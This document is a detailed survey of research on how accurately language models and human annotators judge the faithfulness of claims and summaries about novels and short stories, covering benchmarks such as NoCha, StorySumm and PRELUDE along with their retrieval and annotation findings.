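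| Checker, with the whole book | Sentence pairs | Passage pairs | Whole-book pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12 of 13 | 12 of 24 | 10 of 23 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 13 | 22 of 34 | 21 of 44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 15 | 28 of 48 | 26 of 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 of 15 | 20 of 48 | 21 of 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 of 13 | 10 of 24 | 6 of 23 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 6 of 13 | 9 of 34 | 20 of 44 |
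| All six | 59.8% | 47.6% | 41.6% |

The totals differ because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process others.

The 59.8% for sentence pairs comes from only 15 pairs, which the models attempted 82 times in total, so the drop to 41.6% for whole-book pairs is less impressive than it looks. Gemini 1.5 Pro also accounts for a good part of the gap. Without it, the sentence-pair figure falls to 53.6%, while the whole-book figure hardly changes. GPT-4-Turbo did about equally well on both.

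Karpinska and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for the same pairs appearing repeatedly. The difference between sentence pairs and whole-book pairs was still significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.03), and they detected no difference between passage pairs and whole-book pairs (p = 0.96). So there is some evidence that a claim is easier to check when a sentence or two can settle it, but no good evidence that models find scattered evidence harder than a few paragraphs in one place. With sentence and passage pairs grouped as single-passage claims, the models got 51.0% of them right, against 41.6% of whole-document claims, but the sample is too small for this gap to be strong evidence.

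Genre affected accuracy about as much as evidence scope did. Across the whole collection, the six models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use general knowledge when a story is set in the real world, but must rely on the text when the world is invented. Book length had no clear effect.

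### Giving the checker less to read

Four of the books are collections of short stories or essays. Karpinska and colleagues gave each model a claim about one story, once with the whole collection and once with only that story. The evidence was the same both times, so any difference in the model's answers comes from the extra text.

On the 25 pairs that every model could process both ways, Claude 3 Opus got 8 right when given the whole collection and 18 when given only the single story. GPT-4o went from 12 to 18. The other models gained less, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gained nothing. Irrelevant text can evidently lower accuracy a lot for at least some models. But the models also made many errors without it. None got more than 18 of the 25 pairs right with just the story, even though the stories average only 8,500 tokens.

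Nobody can cut a novel down to the relevant story in this way, so the practical substitute is retrieval. Karpinska and colleagues used BM25, the same word-matching formula as in *FABLES*, to pick the 5, 25 or 50 best-matching excerpts for each claim. The excerpts averaged 285 words each, and GPT-4o judged the claim from those alone.

| Excerpts shown to GPT-4o | Sentence pairs (15) | Passage pairs (48) | Whole-book pairs (58) |
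|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.7% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 66.7% | 43.8% | 29.3% |
| 50 | 73.3% | 45.8% | 41.4% |

Fifty excerpts came to about 17% of a book on average. That was enough for sentence pairs, of which GPT-4o got 11 of 15 right, compared with 8 of 13 when it read the full text. With the excerpts, it did worse than with the full text on passage pairs (45.8% against 64.7%) and on whole-book pairs (41.4% against 47.7%). The comparison is loose because GPT-4o could read only the shorter books in full. Oddly, retrieval seems to have reduced accuracy more on passage pairs than on whole-book pairs, whose evidence is scattered. Possibly the search often found part of the right passage and missed the rest.

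Going from 25 excerpts to 50 added seven whole-book pairs but only one passage pair and one sentence pair, as one would expect if scattered evidence keeps appearing lower in the search ranking. Karpinska and colleagues attribute the weakness on whole-book pairs to the order of the excerpts, which followed the search ranking instead of the story. That is plausible for claims about the order of events, but they didn't test it by sorting the excerpts into story order.

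With only five excerpts, GPT-4o correctly labeled 90.0% of the false claims but only 33.7% of the true ones. It labeled both claims false in 619 of the 1,001 pairs. It probably rejected so many because the instructions told it to answer "true" only if the whole statement was true according to the excerpts. A high detection rate for false claims can therefore result largely from the checker's failure to find the evidence.

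### Correct labels with wrong explanations

Scoring by pairs removes many but not all lucky answers. Each model also had to explain its label, and three of the study's authors read 293 explanations for correct labels, all about books they knew. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest share of wrong explanations, at 16.9%, followed by GPT-4o at 21.7%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 28.3%, GPT-4-Turbo at 45.0% and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 65.9%.

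One of these mistakes involves a claim about the mystery set on a train, that the narrator gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. GPT-4o correctly labeled the claim false, but its evidence was a bloodied handprint and a dripping murder weapon from the prologue. In that passage the narrator, a crime writer, is only describing what mystery prologues usually contain. The victim dies of poison, and the real hint is a remark that the inspiration for the book came from a drink with him.

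In another case, a claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* calls Owen the cousin of a man named Trey, when he is the cousin of the heroine, Sonya. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the claim false, but its explanation treated the part about Trey as correct and wrongly denied that Owen helps solve the novel's mystery. Someone who used this explanation to correct a summary would delete a true statement and leave the error in place.

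Quotations in a model's explanation also didn't guarantee that the explanation or the label was correct. GPT-4o correctly labeled a claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound* but supported the label with a quotation, part of which isn't in the novel. Claude 3 Opus used quotation marks in 49.8% of its explanations for correct labels and 50.0% of those for incorrect ones. Karpinska and colleagues cite earlier research in which people checking claims tended to rely on a model's explanation even when it was wrong.

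### Readers who knew the books

People found the same task easy. Karpinska and colleagues hired a second reader for each of six books and gave these readers almost the same instructions as the models. The readers agreed with the original labels on 148 of 152 claims (97.4%). The fair comparison is with GPT-4o's 76.7%, since both figures count single claims rather than pairs.

The four disagreements seem to come from two pairs. In one, the second reader thought a couple had been engaged for three years, when they had been together for three and engaged for two. The book mentions this only once, so a single sentence settles it. In the other, about *The Great Gatsby*, the original reader had confused the novel with the film.

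The study doesn't report human accuracy by evidence scope. But if about half of the 152 claims depended on the whole book, as in the sorted sample, the readers would have agreed on roughly 95% of those claims even if all four disagreements were among them. Whole-book claims therefore probably gave these readers little trouble.

The way the claims were written and checked made the readers' task easier, though. The instructions required claims to be indisputably true or indisputably false, and two of the study's authors then reviewed every pair and went back to the writer whenever a claim looked subjective. The pairs made this easier because a reviewer could compare the two versions and see whether the false one might be defensible. A claim like the one about Forest's inner conflict in *Divine Rivals* would probably not have passed this review. When two readers in *FABLES* judged unfiltered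 claims from real summaries, they agreed on 91.3% of them. So the whole-book claims that the NoCha readers found easy had definite answers, and the readers had already read the books, which takes at least eight to ten hours for an average book.

### Scores since 2024

All the models in the study are now more than two years old, and their scores are of historical interest only. NoCha's project page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, reports that the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. The team tested the new claims only on models that had beaten guessing on the original set, and only on the latest version from each family.

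Comparable scores for recent models are hard to find. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the claims private, both because the books are under copyright and so that developers can't train on them. They released only the pairs about the four classics, and any current model has probably seen those novels in training, along with a great deal of commentary on them. No pair accuracy seems to have been published for any of the strongest models of 2026, so it isn't known how much of the gap to human readers remains.

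Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent result under NoCha's name in *ClueWeaver*. They wanted a small model that scholars could run on their own computers. Their system divides a novel into segments, and a model called the Finder reads each one and keeps those that contain a concrete clue. A second model, the Interpreter, receives these segments in story order, gives an answer with paragraph numbers, and checks it against the same evidence.

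| Checker | NoCha claims labelled correctly (of 111) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 | 64.9% |
| ClueWeaver | 68 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 67 | 60.4% |
| ClueWeaver's base model, reading the text directly | 55 | 49.5% |

The 64.9% should be compared with GPT-4o's 76.7%, not its 55.8%, because Zhu and colleagues scored single claims, where guessing gives 50%. The lower score doesn't mean that models have got worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano are small, cheap models, and they could use at most about 127,000 tokens of each book and write only 128 tokens in reply, which left little room for reasoning. The claims were probably the public ones about the four classics, at least three of which are slightly or much longer than the 127,000-token limit.

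With 111 claims, a score can easily be off by nine points in either direction, so the top three can't be ranked. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) gives further reason for caution. It compares ways of selecting evidence for a small local model, and one method's accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% across thirty novels. None of the 15 planned comparisons between methods remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

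ClueWeaver's results also show that a correct reference is little evidence of a correct label. Of the 222 paragraph numbers that the Interpreter cited on the NoCha claims, 219 were valid, meaning only that the Finder had passed on those paragraphs. Nearly four in ten of the Interpreter's labels were still wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that the remaining failures often involve clues that are far apart or share few words with the question.

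### Searching a novel or reading all of it

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the choice between retrieval and full text. Du and colleagues tested models with 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese novels more than 320,000. A model wrote the questions from encyclopedia plot summaries and matching passages of the novels. Du and colleagues then removed questions that any of four leading models could answer without the book. This and other filters removed about 90% of the questions.

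Each model answered under three conditions. In simple retrieval, it saw the three passages that best matched the question, about 1,500 tokens in all. In agentic search, it wrote its own queries, read three passages for each, and could search up to eight times before answering. In the full-text condition, it read the entire novel.

| Model | Simple retrieval | Agentic search | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
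| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning (shorter books only) | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% |
| o1 (shorter books only) | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% |

Strong and weak models performed about equally with simple retrieval, which suggests that the search was the bottleneck. With agentic search, which lets a model search again, 72.6% of the questions that no model could answer with simple retrieval were solved by at least one model.

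The strongest models did even better when they read the full text. On books that fit into each model's context window, the averages were 51.5% for simple retrieval, 58.0% for agentic search and 62.4% for full text. The full-text figure is probably too low, because some models did not follow the required answer format after hundreds of pages. The grading program could not read 31.1% of o1's full-text answers. If those were counted as wrong, o1 got about three quarters of the rest right, which would put it level with Claude Opus 4.

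Most models did worse on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to a million tokens. It also did well on Fiction.liveBench, which Epoch AI describes as 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for creative writers. In 2025, The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90% at 192,000 tokens, a length at which accuracy collapsed for OpenAI's o3. Long inputs are therefore no longer a problem for every model, as they were when NoCha appeared.

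However, these questions are easier to answer than summary claims are to check. Du and colleagues asked for answers that were a single number, name or short phrase, which rules out themes and most questions about how a character changes. A question also contains good search terms, and whoever answers it can assume that the answer is somewhere in the book. A false claim may contain misleading terms, and if it describes something that never happens, there is no passage to find.

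Results with newer models point to the same bottleneck. *Narrative World Model* (2026) used 176 questions about long fiction to compare ways of retrieving evidence. With plain retrieval, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 17.6% of them. When the researchers gave them the right chapters, Opus answered all of them and Gemini all but one. Opus had also adjudicated the test's questions, but that doesn't explain Gemini's nearly identical score. These models have little trouble reading the right chapters once someone has picked them out, but for the claim that Iris becomes a key player in the war, finding those chapters would be most of the task.

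## Short stories: errors readers miss and claims they dispute

A reader can keep a whole short story in mind and a model can take it in at once, so the difficulty of finding evidence in a long text can't explain the mistakes that remain. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 25 unpublished stories from nine skilled writers, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and the open model Llama 2 summarised the stories, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work.

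No story was longer than 9,900 tokens, about half an hour's reading. GPT-4 and Claude read each story whole and scored no worse on the longer ones. But the writers gave only 44% of GPT-4's summaries and 30% of Claude's a perfect score for faithfulness. These are old models, and only six of the stories had more than 6,600 tokens, so this is weak evidence about novels. It does show that a model can misread a text even when the text's length isn't the cause.

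Many of the mistakes concerned things a story leaves unsaid. One narrator says that the cold "settled into me", meaning that the narrator died on a mountain top, but the summary said the narrator decided to stay there. Another narrator, who claims to want a small, normal life, says that his new girlfriend is just like him. GPT-4 concluded that they both want a simple life. Nothing else in the story supports this, and the reader has reason to doubt that even the narrator wants such a life. All three models scored somewhat lower on the ten stories with unreliable narrators.

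Seven of the writers also highlighted individual errors. They marked 104 unsupported interpretations and 104 factual errors about actions, characters, feelings, causes and settings. Since summaries usually give most of their space to plot, a larger share of the interpretive statements than of the plot statements was probably wrong. However, nobody counted the interpretive statements that were right. Llama produced 70 of the 104 unsupported interpretations. For GPT-4 and Claude together, the writers marked 34 errors of interpretation and 42 of fact.

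### Errors that careful readers missed

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used even shorter texts so that several groups could check the same summaries. It took 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging 767 words. Three models summarised each story in about a paragraph, giving 96 summaries from six GPT and Claude models in total, the newest of which were GPT-4 and Claude 3.

Faithfulness ratings depended heavily on who the annotators were. In an early comparison, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated 97% of the summaries faithful, while freelancers from Upwork rated 64% faithful and the researchers 45%.

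The researchers dropped Mechanical Turk and had three groups check all 96 summaries in different ways:

- Three Upwork freelancers labelled every sentence and explained each "unfaithful" label. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they had a single verdict.
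- Three other freelancers read a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had drawn up, argued for or against each one, and then judged the summary.

The researchers then merged the results. They accepted every error that they or the first freelancers had found, but reviewed the errors found by the group with GPT-4's list before accepting them. Based on the freelancers' sentence labels alone, 35 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful, compared with 60 after the merger.

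| Who checked | Unfaithful summaries found | Missed | Found by nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 of 60 | 25 | 2 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 of 60 | 17 | 4 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 50 of 60 | 10 | 6 |

The freelancers who labelled sentences missed more errors than any other group, even though researchers would normally take their kappa of 0.85 as a sign of excellent labels. People can evidently agree because they have all overlooked the same thing. The three researchers agreed on only 46% of the summaries before they discussed them.

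GPT-4's list helped this group of freelancers find errors, but it also led them to accept some that weren't there. They rejected 15 summaries that are faithful according to the merged labels. In one story, a woman named Margaret curses the narrator's father. GPT-4 marked a summary as wrong for calling the narrator a victim of the curse, and the freelancers agreed, although the narrator suffers from it too.

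In a one-page story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, cooks dinner, and keeps repeating that her heart is his. When she arrives, he kills her, cuts out her heart and eats it. Claude 2's summary opens by describing a protagonist "who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The freelancers who checked each sentence all missed this error, though it looks obvious once someone points it out. The description fits the first half of the story, and only the ending reveals that he meant her heart literally all along. Even a text this short can have claims that depend on the whole document.

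A stubborn reader could dispute even this error. The narrator ends by looking forward to "a new love" the following year, which could count as dreaming of love, though of a horrible kind.

In ChatGPT's summary of the same story, the man prepares a meal for the woman, but in the story she is puzzled to find only one plate on the table. The researchers caught this error, while both groups of freelancers missed it. Only the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence noticed that a summary of another story calls its narrator "her" in one place and "he" in another. Only the group with GPT-4's list noticed an error in a third summary, where one man both rejects and insults a woman, when in the story it is his husband who insults her. Merging probably helped so much because each group overlooked different things, and there is no reason to think the three groups together found every error.

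Errors by newer models were also harder to spot. The freelancers found 15 unfaithful summaries from the three older models, and all the freelancers rejected the same sentence in nine of them. They found 20 from the three newer models, but all rejected the same sentence in only five.

Incomplete labels also made automatic checkers look better than they were. The best checker that Subbiah and colleagues ran on all 96 summaries used the method from *FABLES*, with GPT-4 judging one claim at a time. Its balanced accuracy was 67.1% against the freelancers' sentence labels, close to the researchers' 68.7%. Against the merged labels, the checker scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%. Part of that gap exists because the researchers' own verdicts went into the merged labels, but anyone who had only the freelancers' labels would have thought the checker was as good as an expert.

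GPT-5, a newer model, did better on easier material, summaries of short non-fiction passages. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that it reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% but still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences. The accuracy score isn't directly comparable with the one for short stories because Ding and colleagues left disputed sentences out of this test, and because readers have to infer much less from a news report than from a story.

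StorySumm told its annotators to ignore "commentary", meaning sentences that interpret a story to find its themes. Its 60 unfaithful summaries therefore contain errors about plot, characters and feelings, and the labels can't be used to estimate how often statements about themes, an important kind of whole-document claim, are wrong.

### Sentences that divide readers

Some of the disagreement among annotators comes from ambiguity in the story rather than carelessness. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* takes its title from the film *Inception*, whose hero spins a top to find out whether he is dreaming. If the top falls, he is awake, but the film ends before the audience can see whether it falls. Viewers can therefore reasonably disagree about a summary in which he has returned to reality.

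Two of the study's authors sorted the sentences that StorySumm's annotators disagreed about into four types. Some use a word that only partly matches the story. Some assume a small, likely detail that the story doesn't state. Some skip a step in the chain of causes, which one reader accepts as abbreviation and another finds misleading. The rest state outright something that the story's author only implied or deliberately left open. Loose wording was the most common problem and spelling out what the author left open was the rarest, so most of these disputes come from how the summary is written rather than from ambiguity in the story.

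Most of the sentences that StorySumm labels unfaithful also belong to one of these four types, so some of the 60 unfaithful summaries may contain nothing that every reasonable reader would call an error. In one story, a girl says "I'll see you tomorrow" to a stray terrier with so much feeling that he thinks Tomorrow is his name. A summary introduces him as "a small terrier named Tomorrow". The researchers counted this as an error because the reader can infer that it isn't his name. But the story is told from the dog's point of view, and a summary that keeps to that point of view is easy to defend.

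People write disputed sentences about as often as models do. Three graduate students wrote summaries of 15 of the stories, and all three annotators gave the same verdict on 76% of their sentences, compared with 73% for the models' summaries. The difference isn't statistically significant. The annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the sentences even though the stories were only a page or two long.

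To test whether ambiguity causes annotators to disagree, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write clear and ambiguous versions of the sentences. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the clear versions but only 27% of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity matters, but the researchers blame annotators' mistakes for many of the disagreements about the clear versions.

### Editing a sentence until it is clear

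The study's proposed solution is the Ambiguity Rewrite Metric. Instead of asking whether a sentence is faithful, it measures what a model would have to change to make the sentence unambiguously faithful. It works as follows:

1. A model receives the story, the summary and one sentence from the summary.
2. It corrects anything that is inconsistent with the story, ambiguous or open to interpretation, with as few changes as possible. If the sentence is clear and accurate, or is only commentary, the model repeats it unchanged.
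3. A program compares the two versions. If they are identical, the sentence passes, and if they differ, the program flags it.
4. For a finer score, the program counts the fewest words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other.
5. The model can also explain its changes, and the number of separate points in the explanation gives another measure of how much was wrong.

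One StorySumm story appears to describe an alien abduction but mentions only strange figures, while the summary calls them aliens. Suppose the summary's sentence is "Aliens abduct the man" and the model changes it to "Strange figures abduct the man". That takes one replacement and one insertion, so the edit distance is 2. The explanation has one point, that nobody in the story identifies the figures as aliens. Readers can accept the new sentence whether or not they are sure the figures are aliens.

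The count measures changes in wording, though, not how serious an error is. Removing a false "not" would take one edit and reverse the meaning of the sentence, while tidying a clumsy but harmless phrase might take six.

To find out whether the edits helped, the researchers showed annotators either the original sentence or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrite:

| | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences |
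|---|---|---|
| All three annotators gave the same verdict | 36.4% | 57.5% |
| At least two called the sentence faithful | 20.5% | 89.4% |
| Annotators preferred this version | 23.1% | 76.9% |

Agreement rose by 21 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with unanimous verdicts on 16 of 44 originals and 27 of 47 rewrites. The increase is statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain.

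The second row of the table suggests that ambiguity was only part of the problem. If most of the originals had been reasonable interpretations, two of three annotators should have accepted more than one in five of them. Claude was probably also correcting many plain errors, and *Is the Top Still Spinning?* cannot separate the two effects. Annotators still disagreed about more than 40% of the rewrites.

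The score also depends heavily on the model and its instructions. GPT-4 changed 203 of the 568 sentences when the instructions covered both errors and ambiguity, but 486 when they covered only subjective wording. Summaries' scores are therefore comparable only when the same model produced them with the same instructions. With Claude, the method identified the sentences that the researchers considered subjective with a balanced accuracy of 69.2%, only slightly better than the 66.2% Claude achieved when asked directly, with a few examples, whether a sentence was objective. The rewrites may be more useful than the score, because they show readers exactly which words caused the problem.

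### One false sentence among true ones

Annotators may also accept a summary they would reject if they applied the rules strictly. Suppose a summary has three sentences, and a checker scores them 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means faithful. Under the usual rule, one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the summary scores 0, the lowest of the three. The average is 0.67. An annotator who goes by general impression will probably call it faithful.

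*Averaging Bias* examines which of these rules human labels resemble. It uses four collections in which each summary, or other generated text, has a single label. Five open models judged every sentence separately, and the paper compares how closely the labels match the lowest sentence score and the average score. If the labels followed the strict rule and the models judged accurately enough, the lowest score should match better. The average matched better for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five models in the other two.

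Some summaries were labeled "faithful" even though they contained at least one sentence that all five models flagged. One annotator reviewed up to 25 of these summaries from each collection and checked those sentences.

| Collection | Share of "faithful" summaries with such a sentence | Summaries reviewed | Sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
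| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

Of the 78 sentences, 61 were unfaithful, which is good evidence that "faithful" labels can hide errors but weaker evidence that people average. HaluEval never asked annotators about the summaries it labelled faithful. It took existing reference summaries and assumed they were accurate. Most of AggreFact-Other isn't summaries, and more than half of it is answers to experts' questions. Some of the confirmed errors are stray web page text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". The other two collections are a better test of how people judge summaries, but their pattern is less consistent.

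People who overlook errors would label summaries in much the same way as people who forgive them. A summary with one false sentence would often pass as faithful and a summary with five rarely would, so the labels would follow the average across sentences. The StorySumm freelancers judged each sentence separately, so they had nothing to average, and they still missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

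*Reading Subtext* provides some evidence that doesn't depend on automatic judges. Writers who knew the stories as well as anyone could scored the summaries for faithfulness, and the top score meant that everything in the summary was correct. Yet they highlighted an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in the summaries they gave this score. They scored the summaries before looking for individual errors, so they too may have overlooked the errors at first rather than forgiven them.

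All of this evidence comes from short texts. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) gives the average document length as 439 tokens in AggreFact and 2,566 in DiverSumm. Even the chemistry papers, the longest group, average about 4,600 tokens, a small fraction of a novel. Summaries of books are longer and contain more true sentences that could make up for a false one, so the bias may well be stronger there. But DiverSumm has the longest documents and summaries of the four collections, and its pattern was no clearer than the others'.

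The bias would matter most for whole-document claims. If nine sentences of a summary report events correctly and the tenth draws a false conclusion from them, the average is 0.9, although the tenth may be the only sentence the reader remembers. A label for the whole summary is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right. Labelling each sentence helps, but one label can still miss an error within a sentence. *Averaging Bias* includes a "faithful" sentence in which a resolution passes with unanimous support. According to the source, the ayes had it, which means only that a majority voted in favour.

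### Whether an interpretation can be wrong

The argument that claims about motives and themes have no single right label is that authors leave things out, often including their characters' reasons. Two readers who notice every detail may still reach different conclusions without either being mistaken. Hiring more annotators won't resolve the disagreement, because a majority vote only shows which conclusion is more popular. Reading more carefully won't resolve it either, because the work doesn't contain the answer, just as *Inception* ends without showing whether the top falls.

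The author can't always settle a dispute over interpretation either. One writer in *Reading Subtext* praised a summary for analysis that "even I—the writer—hadn't done". If a reading can be good without the author having intended it, the author's intention can't be the only test.

On this view, part of any measured error rate for interpretive claims reflects differences in taste, and a checker that disagrees with the label may not be wrong. Studies of novels have mostly avoided this problem. Only 7.2% of the false claims in *FABLES* depended on a subjective judgement, and the NoCha researchers screened such claims out.

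A text with several possible readings still rules out many others. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, includes a passage in which "drop" could mean either sharing a backstory or leaving it out. A summary that picks one of these readings is open to dispute, but one in which the speaker invents the backstory would be wrong on either reading. The models in this test often committed to one interpretation without accounting for details that allowed another.

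StorySumm has a clear example of a claim about feelings that can be refuted. A narrator stands at their mother's grave and remembers her as sweet and witty. Then her voice answers with insults, and the narrator replies that at least she can't hurt them or Hector anymore. All three model summaries of this story described the narrator as enjoying the conversation or taking comfort in it. That is hard to reconcile with the text, though readers might disagree about whether the narrator feels relief, bitterness or both. *Reading Subtext* also suggests that interpretations can be refuted, since the writers judged 104 of them unsupported by the story.

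This suggests a different way of marking such claims. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026), a proposal for testing how well models interpret literature, recommends collecting several human answers to each question while leaving room for others. If a model gives a reading that isn't among those collected, the grader should check it against the text instead of rejecting it.

A summary can also present a contested reading as a reading. "He has returned to reality" is open to dispute, but most viewers could accept "the film suggests that he has returned to reality, and ends before the top falls." The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric relies on the same idea. However, the new claim is weaker. A summary that hedges everything is tedious and not very informative, and a claim that a novel "can be read as" a critique of something is hard to refute. A hedged reading should therefore have support from more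 than one passage, and nothing elsewhere in the text should rule it out. For a claim about a whole novel, checking this takes as much work as checking the original claim.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest for different claims. A claim may have no single right label if it is about a motive the author withholds, an ending left open, or how important something is, such as whether Iris becomes a "key player" in the war or which of several themes is the main one. But a claim about a motive is wrong if the character later reveals a different one, a claim about a feeling is wrong if everything the character says and does contradicts it, and a claim about a theme is wrong if the text never touches on the subject. The claim that Forest is torn between protecting his sister and confronting his past falls between these two groups, because whether it is right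 depends on how much remorse counts as confronting the past.

Many claims that depend on a whole document require no interpretation. For example, a reader may need the entire source to establish whether sales fell every year, how often a character lies, or whether two people ever meet again. But a single word such as "drop" can be open to interpretation. A study that groups these cases together can't show whether a model failed because the evidence was scattered or because the text was ambiguous.

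A third label, "ambiguous", would help to separate errors readers miss from claims they dispute. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked ambiguous sentences in meeting summaries, and two experts made the final decision in each case. The resulting labels had a kappa of about 0.73, so people can agree fairly well that a sentence is ambiguous even when they can't agree on whether it is faithful. Automatic checkers are not yet good at recognizing ambiguity. Ding and colleagues let five models label sentences as ambiguous, and all five missed most of the ambiguous ones. However, fewer than 1% of the sentences in their non-fiction summaries were ambiguous, so there were very few to find.

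## Elapsed time, counts and consistency: questions with whole-document answers

Some questions take a whole document to answer but involve little subjective judgment, such as how much time passes in a novel, where each character ends up, or whether complaints became more common over five years. When a model gets these wrong, the cause is usually a failure to combine the evidence rather than ambiguity in the text. Sound claims about trends and arcs also require combining evidence from across the document.

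Researchers have difficulty establishing the right answers to these questions. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tried to do so without human readers. They took 40 English novels from Project Gutenberg, ten in each of four length bands, and asked seven models from early 2025 to summarise each novel in one sentence per chapter, give every character's last known location, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

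The reference answers came from each model's own reading of a novel, one chapter at a time. Hamilton and colleagues joined the model's chapter summaries, took the last location it recorded for each character, and added up its time estimates. They then gave the same model the entire novel and scored how closely its new answers matched the reference answers, from 0 to 1. In the workshop version of the study, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026) conclude that none of the seven models has a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

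These are the 2025 scores for novels of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 64,000 to 128,000, and more than 128,000, in that order:

| Model | Summary | Locations | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.27, 0.16, 0.09 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.77, 0.74, 0.77 | 0.10, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.57, 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75, 0.69, 0.72 | 0.14, 0.09, 0.05 | 0.67, 0.54, 0.63 |
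| DeepSeek V3 | 0.80, 0.69, 0.30 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.00 | 0.58, 0.61, 0.45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.73, 0.62, – | 0.19, 0.11, – | 0.47, 0.59, – |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.66, 0.16, – | 0.25, 0.01, – | 0.54, 0.50, – |
| Qwen 3 32b | 0.73, 0.62, – | 0.06, 0.04, – | 0.64, 0.56, – |

The conclusion holds best for locations, where all seven models did worse once the novels passed 64,000 tokens. It is too sweeping for summaries, since GPT-4.1's score didn't fall. The time estimates are hard to interpret because the models matched the references about as well when given only the title and author. They may have been guessing how much time a novel of that kind usually covers.

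A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong. In Anthony Trollope's *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, a woman in a Paris hotel puts a mustard plaster on the wrong man's throat. When GPT-4.1 summarized that chapter alone, it called him a sleeping stranger. When given the whole story, it called him Mr. Jones, who turns out to be engaged to her sister. The second summary identifies him more precisely, but any difference from the first lowers the score.

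Adding up chapter answers is especially unreliable for elapsed time. If two chapters each cover one day but are set ten years apart, the sum is two days, and a model that correctly answered "ten years" would get a very low score. The test shows that models become less consistent with themselves in longer novels, which is a warning sign, but it can't measure how often they are wrong.

### Whether an invented past fits the book

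Human labels solve this problem but are slow to collect. For *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had two models invent 795 details about the earlier lives of 40 characters from 13 novels. Four annotators, each working on books they had read several times, decided whether each detail fitted the original story, taking about ten minutes per item. Since the details are new, models can't have read the answers anywhere. Without any text, GPT-4o got 80.2% right on a sample of NoCha's public claims, which are about famous classics. On a sample of the *PRELUDE* items, it got only 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

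Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of the book. That is exactly the share of items that no single fact in the book refutes (701 of 795), so it evidently includes all 434 items that fit the book. Including them makes sense, because nobody can know that an invented past fits without checking it against everything the character does. Of the 361 items that don't fit, a single fact refutes 94, and the other 267 clash more broadly with the plot, a character or the style of the book.

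One item is about Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. In the invented backstory, he joins the Jesuits, goes to Goa in India and secretly studies an ancient medical text, which leads to his later expertise in toxicology. A checker has to work out what would be different in the novel if this were true, then look for it in everything Faria says, teaches and does, because a search for "Goa" won't settle the question. The annotators rejected the item because Faria never shows any expertise in medicine or toxicology, and added that he doesn't speak Hindi.

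In another item, Faria enters the University of Bologna at 12 and causes a sensation by deciphering an alchemist's manuscript. The novel doesn't mention this either, but the annotators accepted it because it suits a learned man. Unlike the Goa story, which gives Faria a skill he should later show, the Bologna story only adds to learning he already has. Absence is evidence against a claim only if the text would probably have mentioned the thing, and readers can disagree about that, so even these answers depend partly on judgement. The annotators' kappa was 0.78, and most of the disputes they couldn't resolve were about how to interpret a character, what the author had left open, or where to set a cutoff.

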